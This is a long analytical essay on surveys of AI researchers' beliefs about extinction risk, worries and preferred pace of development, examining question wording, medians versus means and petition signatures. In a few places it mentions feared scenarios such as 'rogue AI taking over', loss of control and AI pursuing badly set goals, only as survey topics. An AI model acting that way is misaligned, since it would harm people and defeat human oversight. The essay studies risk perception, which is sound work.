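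The first question produced a much lower mean in 2023 than the explicit ones, which is odd because "extremely bad" is at least as broad as extinction and respondents were assuming that HLMI would arrive. Suppose a researcher is 80% sure that HLMI will exist and puts 9% on an extremely bad outcome if it does. That contributes 0.8 × 9 = 7.2 points to her overall probability of catastrophe. To reach 16.2%, she would need another 9 points from the 20% of futures without HLMI, which would require a 45% chance of catastrophe in those futures. Hardly anyone can believe that weaker AI is so much more dangerous. The format is a likelier explanation, because a person who divides 100% among five outcomes has less left for the worst one than a person who fills in a blank about a single danger.

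Grace and colleagues say that answers to the two questions were close, and suggest that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes respondents had in mind were extinction or something like it. The medians support this but the means do not. Grace is more cautious in the FAQ. Some respondents commented on dangers other than extinction, and she says it is unclear how much of their probability was for literal extinction. A 2022 forecasting tournament run by Ezra Karger and colleagues asked specifically about extinction. Grace and colleagues report that its AI experts gave a median of 3% for AI-caused extinction by 2100. The group was small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 10%.

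### Why the median is 5% and the mean is 16%

Five invented researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 64%. The median is the middle answer, 5%. The mean is the sum divided by five:

(0 + 1 + 5 + 10 + 64) / 5 = 80 / 5 = 16

The last researcher supplies 64 of the 80 points. If she changed her answer to 20%, the mean would drop to 7.2% and the median would stay at 5%. If the middle researcher's answer changed from 5% to 2%, the median would drop to 2%, but the mean would only drop to 15.4%.

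The real answers to the "any AI cause" question are lopsided in the same way. Grace and colleagues report an interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the answers, of 19 points. The median is 5%, so the bottom of that range is between 0% and 5%, and the top is between 19% and 24%. About a quarter of respondents therefore gave 19% or more, and their answers pull the mean far above the median.

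The median describes a typical respondent. The mean is the probability that someone would reach by treating every respondent as equally likely to be right, so it suits a person who has to plan for the danger and cannot tell whom to believe. However, a few careless or extreme answers can shift it. Neither figure represents a consensus among researchers, since their answers range from zero to near certainty.

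"Half of researchers give at least 5%" means that at least half of the people who answered a particular question wrote 5% or more. It is equally true that half of them wrote 5% or less. Someone who writes 5% thinks there is a 95% chance that no catastrophe will happen, so the phrase doesn't mean that half of researchers expect one. In 2022, only 9% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 50% or more, up from 3% in 2016, according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* A quarter of the 2022 respondents put the chance at zero, according to the AI Impacts wiki. The phrase also covers only the researchers who replied, who were 15% of those contacted in 2023.

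The median can also hide changes of opinion. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%, and 38% gave at least 10%. So 20% gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and most of them probably wrote exactly 5%. When so many respondents give the same answer, the median can stay there even as other answers change. Between 2022 and 2023, the share who gave 10% or more fell from 48% to 38% and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, but the median was 5% in both years, as in 2016.

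The median can also drop suddenly. If another 9% of the 2023 respondents had written 2% instead of 5%, it would have fallen below 5%. This makes the one low result in the series of surveys less surprising. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, put almost the same five outcomes to researchers in 2019 and got a median of 2% for "extremely bad" from 373 answers. Most of their respondents were also judging a weaker machine than HLMI as AI Impacts defines it, one that only had to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

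The fall from 48% to 38% on the first question seems to be weak evidence that researchers became less worried between 2022 and 2023, because the mean answers to the explicit questions barely changed. They went from 15.7% to 16.2% for any AI cause, and from 20.5% to 19.4% for loss of control. Only 149 people answered the "any AI cause" version in 2022, but even a sample that small would probably have been enough to show a fall of five points.

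### Hope and fear in the same answer

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, something like extinction. For example, one of them might have answered 25% extremely good, 35% on balance good, 20% neutral, 10% on balance bad and 10% extremely bad, which makes a good outcome three times as likely as a bad one.

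About 33% of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones but still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Since 58% of all respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least that chance, more than half of them thought good outcomes more likely. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one. Overall, 64% of respondents put some probability on both extremes.

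Most AI researchers expect good results, but most also see at least a 5% chance of disaster. In 2023 the polling firm Generation Lab asked 216 computer science professors how they felt about where "we will land with AI in the end". Grace and colleagues report that 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic and 17% somewhat or extremely pessimistic. The optimistic share is close to the 68% in the AI Impacts survey, but because the poll used a single scale from optimism to pessimism, it doesn't show how many of the optimists also feared a catastrophe.

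The means show how a whole group divided its 100%, because each respondent's five numbers add up to 100% and so do the five means, apart from rounding. In 2022 the means were 24% for extremely good, 26% for on balance good, 18% for neutral, 17% for on balance bad and 14% for extremely bad, according to AI Impacts. Medians need not add up to 100%. The five medians from Zhang and colleagues were 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%, a total of 75%. The missing 25% is an artifact, because the middle respondent for one outcome is usually a different person from the middle respondent for another.

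Grace and colleagues report that the median probability researchers gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022, and was 10% again in 2023. The median probability of disaster changed less.

### Two experiments with dates

The same survey contains larger tests of wording in its questions about when machines will match people. Half of the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and said how many years it would take for HLMI to reach each one. The other half received three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and said how likely HLMI would be by the end of each. Both formats cover the same forecast, so someone who expects a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years should answer "20 years" for 50% in the first and "50%" for 20 years in the second.

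The people who gave years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues assigned the formats at random, so the difference must come from the format. They had found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022. Zhang and colleagues found it too, with forecasts 57% shorter from the people who gave years. One possible reason is that people avoid high probabilities, so when given a fixed date they write a lower probability than their own expectations imply.

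The published date for HLMI, 2047, combines the two formats with equal weight. Separately, the formats would have given dates of about 2040 and 2057. Grace and colleagues say they do not know which is more accurate.

A second experiment compared forecasts about tasks, which the definition of HLMI refers to, with forecasts about occupations. The combined forecast of the 1,714 respondents who gave dates for HLMI put a 50% chance on its arrival by 2047. Another 774 estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every, or nearly every, job. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022.

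Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap between the two dates, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue "without major negative disruption", which should make its date somewhat earlier. And before the question about all occupations, respondents had estimated automation dates for the jobs of truck drivers, shop assistants, surgeons and AI researchers, and had then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone thinking of "tasks" in general.

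Adding research on bias to the survey's examples of AI safety research did not change how much priority respondents wanted for such research. But asking about occupations instead of tasks can move the predicted date by 69 years, so the probabilities of catastrophe may also be sensitive to wording. The three extinction questions test this only in part, because they vary the cause and the deadline but always have respondents write a percentage in a blank space. If people are bad at expressing the likelihood of rare events as percentages, the answers to all three questions will contain the same error and still agree with one another.

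### Very small probabilities

People usually give round numbers when they write percentages. If respondents choose among 1%, 5% and 10%, then "5%" covers roughly everything from 3% to 7%. This rounding does little harm if readers don't treat the median as precise.

Very small probabilities are harder. A one-in-100,000 chance is 0.001%, but a person unused to such numbers may write 1% to mean "very unlikely", which is a thousand times too high. Karger and colleagues, at the Forecasting Research Institute, tested a different format on college graduates from the general public. They first told participants how unlikely some rare events are, giving the odds of dying from a lightning strike as 1 in 300,000, and had them write their own answers as "1 in X". Grace and colleagues report that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI were almost a million times lower in this format than in the ordinary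 one. A millionfold drop would turn 2% into 1 in 50 million.

The new format changed both the examples and the way participants answered. The lightning figure may have helped participants understand how small a probability can be. It may also have acted as an anchor, pulling their estimates towards it whether or not it was relevant. Nobody can tell from this experiment whether the lower estimates were closer to what participants believed.

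It was also a test of the public. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's experts, most of whom already had views on the subject, and on its superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. A commenter agreed but said a smaller effect could still be huge. If the experts' estimates fell by a factor of 10,000, a 5% chance would become 1 in 200,000, and most people would think about the danger very differently. Nobody appears to have tried the odds format on a sample of AI researchers, so how much it would affect their answers is unknown.

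Grace gives several reasons in the AI Impacts FAQ for doubting that this effect is large. Someone who feels obliged to enter a whole number, and whose real estimate is one in a million, would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents gave 10%, 50% or more, which would be a strange way to express a tiny chance. She had seen the effect in only one experiment. People who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, against 5% among people who had thought little about them. Grace would expect the opposite if exposure to small odds made people lower their estimates.

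Her first two points are good evidence that respondents were not rounding tiny numbers up to 5%. They are weaker evidence against the possibility that many respondents had no definite number in mind and made one up to suit the format. The college graduates presumably weren't rounding up from one in 50 million either, yet their answers fell drastically when the format changed. The comparison by amount of thought is hard to interpret, because worry may have led some people to think about the subject. A team that already assigns questions at random could easily test the effect of the format by asking half of the respondents for percentages and half for odds, with and without the examples.

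Another format asks respondents to choose from ranges. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of an event audience at Harvard University that adapted the "any AI cause" question in this way. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, about ten times the researchers' median. The ranges may explain part of the gap, but other differences make it impossible to tell how much. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the 2023 survey.

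### Agreeing that a catastrophe is plausible

A survey can also ask about catastrophe without asking for a probability. In May and June 2022, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP) to accept or reject a list of controversial statements. Of the respondents who took a side, 36% agreed it is "plausible" that the "decisions" of AI systems could bring about a disaster before 2100 on at least the scale of an "all-out nuclear war".

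Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree. The team deliberately left out a neutral option and told people to choose a weak answer if they leaned even slightly to one side. Respondents could also say that the question was ill-posed, that they knew too little or that they preferred not to answer. The 36% leaves out people who gave these last three answers and includes those who agreed only weakly.

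Agreeing with the statement commits a researcher to less than it may seem. "Plausible" has no number attached, so two researchers who both put the chance at 2% could give different answers. A researcher could also agree without expecting human extinction, machines with goals of their own, or artificial general intelligence. She might fear, for example, that a faulty early-warning system will set off a nuclear exchange. Still, a researcher whose greatest fear is that terrorists will use AI to design a virus might disagree with the statement, since the decision to release the virus would be a human one.

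For these reasons the 36% is not comparable with the 38% of AI Impacts respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. An NLP researcher who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% could be counted in the 36% but not in the 38%. The reverse could be true of one who gave a 15% chance to a catastrophe two centuries away.

The statement drew many complaints. Some respondents thought "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong and said they would have agreed with something milder. Michael and colleagues conclude that 36% understates how many researchers are seriously concerned about AI's negative effects. That is probably true of harm in general, but not necessarily of catastrophe on this scale, because some who called it plausible may have thought it too unlikely to worry about. Others objected to the word "decisions" because they thought every AI decision goes back to human choices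 about data, design and use. Agreement was higher among women (46%) and people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority in the field (53%). Michael and colleagues suggest that the harm existing technology has done to these groups may have made them more pessimistic about managing dangerous technology in future.

### The objection that naming extinction suggests it

Critics of the AI Impacts survey say its questions introduce the idea they are meant to measure. Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he found many of the questions slanted. In Scientific American, he objected to questions that require respondents to assume HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts, and said almost any answer to them could support alarming conclusions. Tim van Erven, who took part and regretted it, complained that the survey raises the possibility of human extinction without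 explaining how AI would cause it.

Grace replied in the magazine that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should cover the question. The AI Impacts FAQ adds that half of the respondents rated everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before the survey first mentioned extinction, and that the explicit extinction question came at the end for everyone. All respondents had already read the word "extinction" by the time they answered that question.

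The assumption that HLMI will exist can't explain the high answers, because only the first question contains it and that question had the lowest mean. Critics who want a probability without that assumption can use the answers to the explicit questions, which are higher. Van Erven is right that the questions leave the mechanism vague. But the version that comes closest to specifying one, loss of control, received the highest estimates, so a more detailed account of how AI might cause extinction could well have raised the estimates.

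The general worry about suggestion has better support. Extinction is only an example in one of the first question's five categories, but it is the whole subject of the second question, and the mean rose from 9% to 16.2%. The increase is what we would expect if attention to a danger makes it seem more likely, though the difference in format could also have caused it. Suggestion cannot account for every answer, since a quarter of the 2022 respondents gave a probability of zero even though the question included the words "human extinction".

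An open question, such as the one from O'Donovan and colleagues, avoids naming a danger but doesn't produce a probability, and a survey can't ask for the probability of extinction without mentioning extinction. A critic could still measure part of the effect of mentioning dangers by using the published data to compare the "extremely bad" answers of people who had just rated everyday risks with those of people who had not.

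## Asking what worries researchers most

O'Donovan and colleagues asked respondents, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and gave them a blank box for the answer, so they could write about anything from human extinction to electricity use. The difficulty with such a question is turning thousands of written answers into percentages.

### Sorting 3,718 answers

Of the 4,260 people whose responses the UCL team analysed, 3,718 wrote something in the box. The team first tried software that groups similar texts, but found it unhelpful and sorted the answers by hand. One researcher read a tenth of them and drew up 65 topic codes. The team discussed these and then coded all the answers, giving each up to three codes. The final list had 51 codes.

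The most common worry was malicious use, in 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). The public's poor understanding of AI came up in 5.4%, hype in 5.1%, and alignment and control in 4.0%. Existential risk came up in 3.4%, or about 126 answers, making it the sixteenth most common topic. A few people (1.4%) wrote that nothing worried them, and 1.0% worried that progress might slow down.

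The question asked for one thing, but the percentages for all the codes add up to about 137%, so the average answer had about 1.4 codes. The 3.4% therefore includes people who mentioned existential risk alongside another worry.

In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the primary coder, Karanam, acknowledges that subjective judgement shaped the codes. Some boundaries between codes are hard to see. The team defines misuse as incorrect or inappropriate use, but its example is an answer about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds more like malicious use. Karanam adds that few people who wrote about misuse explained who would misuse AI or how. Researchers usually check this kind of work by having two people code the same answers separately and measuring how often they agree, but O'Donovan and colleagues report no agreement rate.

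Broader groups of codes are more reliable because they don't depend on how the coders subdivided them. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. The UCL team points out that these respondents treat the technology as neutral and blame its users. Smaller numbers blamed the technology itself or the people who build it, citing opaque models, the profit motive or the concentration of power in a few companies.

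### Where existential risk ends and alignment begins

A person who feared losing control of AI might not be counted in the 3.4%, because alignment and control had its own code. Three other codes also cover worries about advanced AI. The table shows all five codes, with examples from O'Donovan and colleagues.

| Code | Share of answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Using AI for high-stakes decisions "without knowing that is aligned with our interests" |
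| Existential risk | 3.4% | "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | "I think the most interesting one is AGI." |
| Safety | 1.6% | "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety." |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% | "Eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable |

The coders often had only a few words to judge whether someone was thinking of a catastrophe. The person worried about high-stakes decisions could have meant a machine that takes over the world or one that wrongly rejects loan applications. The answer about disempowerment got a separate code, although the AI Impacts questions treat permanent and severe disempowerment as equivalent to extinction. A fear that terrorists will use AI to design a virus would probably count as malicious use, even if the respondent expects the virus to kill nearly everyone.

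A single code for existential risk, alignment and control would have covered 7.4% of answers (3.4% + 4.0%) if no answer had both of the original codes, and 4.0% if every answer about existential risk was also about alignment. The four codes about the use of AI overlapped very little, since their shares add up to 26.8% and nearly 25% of answers had at least one of them. With a similar overlap, the merged code would cover about 7% of answers and rank about fourth, level with jobs, whereas existential risk alone ranks sixteenth. Merging all five codes in the table would give at most 12.0%, which is more than the share for malicious use.

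The 12% overestimates how many people wrote about catastrophe, since it includes answers such as calling AGI "interesting". Anyone who merges the codes for advanced AI should also merge the codes for how people use AI, and the merged group about use would still be about twice as large as the one about advanced AI. But the 3% is only the lowest of several defensible figures. Karanam partly concedes this, writing that the figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI.

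Researchers' worries also varied with whether they thought AGI was inevitable. Among those who did, 5% worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Hype worried 2% of those who thought AGI inevitable and 10% of the rest.

### The same researchers with a list to choose from

The UCL team took some of its closed questions from a 2023 survey of the British public by the Office for National Statistics. Among researchers, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks and 9% thought that the risks outweigh the benefits, compared with 57% and 28% of the UK public. Tech Brew (2025) reported that the 87% consisted of 54% who saw more benefits than risks and 33% who saw them as roughly equal.

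Researchers and the public disagreed more about benefits than about harms. Fewer than 1% of researchers said AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. When choosing possible harms from a list, both groups most often picked disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Researchers' next most common choice was reduced social interaction, while the public's was worse customer service. These comparisons are rough, because the researchers worked in 92 countries and answered in a different year from the public. However, O'Donovan and colleagues found no substantial differences between UK-based researchers and the rest.

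The percentages were far higher when researchers chose from a list than when they wrote their own answers. According to Tech Brew, 77% of the researchers selected misinformation and fake news, 65% the use of data without consent and 59% cybercrime. Yet misinformation came up in only 8.8% of the written answers about what worried people most. A researcher can worry about a risk without naming it as their greatest worry, so the 3.4% figure for extinction doesn't show that nearly all researchers are relaxed about it.

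### Measuring concern and hope separately

Between August and October 2024, Pew Research Center also gave its 1,013 US experts a list, but asked how concerned they were about each item. Of these experts, 70% were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. About 65% had the same level of concern about AI impersonating people, 55% about biased decisions, 37% about weaker connections between people and 25% about job losses. Extinction was not among the seven items, so the results don't show how it would have ranked.

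The closest question was how likely AI is to "cause major harm to humans" in the next 20 years. Twenty per cent of the experts thought this extremely or very likely, 30% somewhat likely, and 46% not too likely or not at all likely. "Major harm" could mean a series of fatal car crashes or a world war, so we can infer little from the 20% about how likely the experts think extinction is.

Most of the experts (56%) still expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, while 15% expected a negative one. Among the public, 17% expected a positive effect and 35% a negative one. Male experts were more hopeful than female experts, with 63% of men and 36% of women expecting a positive effect. In the UCL survey, women were twice as likely as men to name bias as their main worry (8% against 4%). Men made up 81% of that sample, so its overall results mostly reflect men's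 views.

Bao and colleagues designed their survey to detect whether people have high hopes and serious worries about AI at the same time. In spring 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, they asked AI scientists at US institutions how likely AI was to bring benefits, such as better health, and social risks, such as giving some people too much power. They then grouped people with similar patterns of answers, using a statistical method called latent profile analysis. O'Donovan and colleagues report the results for the 2,352 scientists and for a sample of the public.

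| Profile | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent: high risks and high benefits | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous: middling risks and benefits | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive: high benefits, low risks | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical: high risks, low benefits | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent: low risks and low benefits | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The largest group of scientists expected both high risks and high benefits. If UCL's respondents were similar, many of the 87% who thought that benefits at least balance risks also thought the risks were large. Only the sceptical scientists (9.5%) would clearly belong with the 9% of UCL's respondents who said the risks are greater. The sizes of the five groups depend partly on the statistical method, so small differences between them mean little. But a single question about the balance of risks and benefits cannot distinguish researchers who expect a lot of both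 from those who expect little of either.

### How a 10% chance of extinction fits with a worry about misuse

A researcher might think there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually cause human extinction. She might also be nearly certain that people will misuse AI, because she edits a journal and every week rejects papers with references that a chatbot made up. If AI Impacts asked her for the probability of extinction, she could honestly answer 10%, which would put her among the 38% to 51% who gave at least that figure. If the UCL team then asked what one thing worries her most, she could honestly answer "misuse" and would not count towards the 3%.

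The UCL question measures what worries people most. Someone who names misuse may give extinction any probability, so neither result can refute the other.

A rough calculation shows that the two results are compatible. Suppose both surveys reached people with the same views, and everyone who named existential risk would have given it a chance of at least 10%. Then about 9% (3.4 / 38) of the people who gave it that chance would also have named it as their main worry. The equivalent figure for misinformation is about 11% (8.8 / 77). The comparison is loose, because selecting an item from a list takes less conviction than giving extinction a 10% chance. Still, it suggests that researchers who take any given danger seriously usually name something else when they can name only one.

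The imagined researcher could believe there is a 10% chance that everyone dies and still write about made-up references, because people don't worry about things in proportion to the expected harm. Many drivers worry more about traffic than about a fatal crash, although they know which is worse. The wording of the UCL question may also have led researchers to think about the present, because it asks about "AI", while the AI Impacts questions about extinction refer to "future" advances or systems. Her answer is still some reason to doubt that she really believes the 10%, since a 10% chance of extinction is far worse than any number of made-up references, and researchers may hold their probabilities loosely.

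The best evidence comes from a 2023 survey in which Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents to rate their concern about eleven scenarios. The share who chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern was 86% for the spread of false information, 79% for the manipulation of public opinion, 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, 73% for AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses, and 71% for worsening inequality. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh, just below bias.

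Respondents to the survey known for its extinction probabilities also put misinformation first and runaway AI well down the list. This makes it unlikely that AI Impacts simply sampled researchers preoccupied with extinction and UCL sampled researchers who ignore it. But for each of the eleven scenarios, including the catastrophe from badly set goals, more than 30% of respondents thought substantial or extreme concern was warranted. That is about nine times the share of UCL answers that mentioned existential risk, and Grace and colleagues found it without asking for a probability.

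### The dispute over probability questions

O'Donovan and colleagues argue against asking for the probability of extinction, partly because the resulting numbers hide uncertainty and disagreement. They draw on Donald MacKenzie's work in the sociology of technology, according to which the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than people one step removed. If that is true of AI, many researchers would answer honestly with a list of doubts, and a percentage makes those doubts look like a measurement.

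This is a good argument against quoting the median alone, and the large effects of wording on forecast dates support it, but it is a weaker argument against asking for probabilities at all. The full spread of the AI Impacts answers shows how much researchers disagree, and a researcher who is very unsure can give some probability to both good and bad outcomes. The UCL question gives her no way to show how sure she is.

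The UCL paper also concludes that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain, but its data don't establish this. It mainly compares researchers with the public, and the researchers were more positive and sometimes had firmer opinions. On a question about training data, 5% of them answered "don't know", compared with 25% of the UK public in another survey. Testing MacKenzie's idea would require comparing researchers with people who work near AI without developing it, such as managers who buy AI systems.

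Asking for three worries in order would also have captured the dangers that many people rank second, and the team could have asked the same people for a probability. The answers are also old, dating from June and July 2024. The team released its first report, *Visions, values, voices*, in March 2025, but the paper with the 3% result is from March 2026 and describes researchers' worries in the present tense. By then the answers were about twenty months old, and AI had become much more capable.

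O'Donovan and colleagues go furthest beyond their data when they conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. The phrase comes from a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They base the conclusion on the finding that respondents worried mainly about how others will use AI, but this worry is compatible with any view of how powerful AI will become. Someone who expects superintelligence within ten years may worry most about who will control it. In the same survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. The 51% doesn't show that most researchers expect superintelligence, because the survey didn't define AGI, but it fits poorly with the claim that they see AI as normal technology.

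The paper ends by recommending that policymakers and researchers work on risks that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". This assumes that the most common worries deserve the most attention, which a survey of worries can't establish. Few homeowners would name fire as their biggest worry about their house, but they would still need a fire station.

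## What researchers say their field should aim for

Two researchers who both fear that criminals will misuse AI may still want different responses, such as slowing the whole field down or speeding up work on defences. Survey teams have therefore also asked whether the field should try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), how fast it should move and how much effort it should put into safety.

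### General AI as a goal

Grace and colleagues list OpenAI, Meta, DeepMind and Anthropic among the leading companies that aim to create AI with general human-level abilities or AI that transforms society. Researchers in the wider field seem more hesitant. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% of respondents to AAAI's survey for its 2025 report gave priority to designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" and 23% to "the direct pursuit of AGI".

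These two shares add up to 100%, so the result doesn't show how many people wanted both or neither. A researcher could want both, because AGI is a kind of system, and any system can meet or miss the standard of an acceptable balance of risk and benefit. Researchers would choose the first option if they thought nobody should ever build AGI, found the idea of AGI meaningless, wanted it in fifty years, or were working towards it now but would release nothing until the risks were acceptable.

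The 77% could include all four of these people, so it doesn't measure how many researchers reject AGI as a goal. The 23% is easier to interpret, because these respondents chose the direct pursuit of AGI even though few people would say they want systems with an unacceptable level of risk. Two separate questions would have avoided the problem, one about whether AGI should be a goal and one about how much risk developers may take to reach it.

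The survey also provides little information about the companies trying to build AGI. Only 19% of AAAI's respondents gave a corporate research environment as their main affiliation, and that category covers any company with a research department.

In the same survey, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. Scaling up means training larger models on more data with more computing power. This forecast affects what the field should aim for. If it is correct, anyone who wants AGI should fund new ideas, and there is less reason to fear that the next large data centre will produce it.

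The 76% could still think AGI is near, because new methods could arrive soon. "Current AI approaches" meant the methods in use when the AAAI panel worked on its report, from the summer of 2024 to the spring of 2025. If developers have since reached a new level of ability by adding a technique that didn't exist then, the respondents could say they were right about scaling. A critic could reply that the new technique is just another part of the same approach. The question doesn't specify how much a method has to change before it stops being a current one, so it gives no way to settle this.

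In UCL's 2024 survey, 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. Agreeing doesn't mean they want it built, but the belief does affect which aims make sense. For a researcher who thinks somebody will build AGI whatever she does, refusing to work on it achieves little, and the remaining choices are about who builds it, how safely and how soon.

### How fast to go

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents what pace of AI development worldwide, up to 2028, would leave them "most optimistic for humanity's future". 5% chose "much slower", 30% "somewhat slower", 27% the current speed, 23% "somewhat faster" and 16% "much faster". Slightly more respondents favored faster progress (39%) than slower progress (35%), and 80% chose the current speed, "somewhat slower" or "somewhat faster".

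Respondents had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. In practice, a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a competitor, and many people who would like the whole world to slow down oppose slowing their own laboratory or country. The assumption lets the question measure what researchers would want if they didn't have to worry about rivals. It also means that the 35% doesn't measure support for any actual policy. Someone could feel most optimistic about slower progress and still think that every available way of enforcing it would do more harm than good.

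"Current speed" is also ambiguous. When the same team asked people to compare the two halves of their time in their own area of AI, 60% said progress had been faster in the second half and 17% said the first. If progress keeps accelerating, a respondent who picks the current speed might want the pace to stay where it is or to keep increasing as before. Anyone who wanted AI to keep advancing at its 2023 pace, and who thinks it now advances much faster, should want it to slow down.

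In the summer of 2024, the UCL team asked about developing AI as quickly as possible. About four in ten respondents were against it and 29% were in favour, Tech Brew reported. The opponents may not all have wanted a slowdown, since people who were happy with the existing pace could also oppose going as quickly as possible. In the AI Impacts survey, 35% wanted slower progress and about 84% didn't choose "much faster", so the equivalent level of opposition there could lie anywhere between those figures. The UCL result is near the bottom of that range, although the two teams surveyed different people.

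Respondents in industry and academia differed on whether AI companies should need permission to use training data. Among industry respondents, 25% thought companies should be free to train on any publicly available data, compared with 20% of the British public. Academics were close to the public on this, and were even more likely to say that companies should need explicit permission from the original creator. Such a rule would slow developers down, but people may support it because they care about copyright, without having a view on how fast AI should develop.

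The most recent figure is much higher. In the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced ("frontier") systems. We could not check who ran the survey, whom they invited, how many people replied or how they worded the question. Each of these could greatly affect what the result means. For example, a majority would be more surprising, and more important, among authors at the main machine-learning conferences than among people who attend safety workshops.

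Even apart from the sampling, comparing the 35% from 2023 with the "more than half" from 2026 is not a safe way to judge whether researchers have changed their minds. The 2023 question was about all AI progress and offered no option to stop. The 2026 result covers only frontier systems, and it combines people who want a modest slowdown with people who want development to end, two groups that may agree on very little.

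The share of researchers who want slower progress could also rise without anyone changing their mind. In 2023, 35% wanted slower progress and 27% wanted the current speed. If everyone in the second group meant the exact pace of 2023, and progress has sped up since, they would now want it to slow down too, making a majority of 62%. Not all of them can have meant this, so the shift would be smaller.

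The best test would be to ask a similar group the 2023 question again. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, and its lead researcher, Katja Grace, wrote in July 2025 that the results "should be out soon". She was replying to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), a forum post asking for newer figures. AI Impacts does not seem to have published the results yet. Even the 2024 answers would predate most of the progress that could have changed researchers' minds.

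### Why signatures can't be turned into a percentage

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies signed the public statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which argues that society may need more time to deal with new risks, but that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone.

The signatories ask the US government for tools that would make it possible to slow down AI development. Stan (2026) notes in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that they don't call for a pause now. A researcher who thinks the present speed is fine could sign to have the option of slowing down later, so it would be a mistake to count the signatories as supporters of a slowdown. The signatures also don't show how many of their colleagues agree with them.

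On 28 July, Stan counted 1,134 signatures on the statement. A day later there were more than 1,200, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). By September there were 1,386, 22% more than Stan's count. Some of the later signatories may have changed their minds over the summer, but others probably hadn't heard of the statement before.

The 1,386 signatures would be 28% of the people eligible to sign if there were 5,000 of them, and 3% if there were 50,000. The number eligible is unclear because the statement isn't only for researchers. One of the best-known signatories is the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and a company could reasonably count its engineers, lawyers and office managers as employees too.

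Even with the right denominator, the signatures wouldn't show what share of researchers agree, because a person who hasn't signed may disagree, not have seen the statement, dislike one sentence of it, or prefer to keep out of public debates. A petition is like a survey in which only people who answer "yes" return the form. In the formula for missing answers, the share of respondents who hold the view is then always 100%, whatever the rest of the workforce thinks. The signatures therefore set only a minimum for the number of people who were willing to support the request.

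Signatures are also public, so employers may influence who signs. Stan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the statement, and the signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A junior employee might sign partly to agree with the boss, while someone at a company that hadn't endorsed the statement might fully agree with it but not sign. Anonymous surveys largely avoid both problems.

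The comments that some signatories added show that they held a range of opinions. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Laura Weidinger of Google said, more mildly, that people should take care when introducing a technology as transformative as electricity. Ilya Sutskever, whose comment appears in a later copy of *Pacing the Frontier*, supported international action but warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse".

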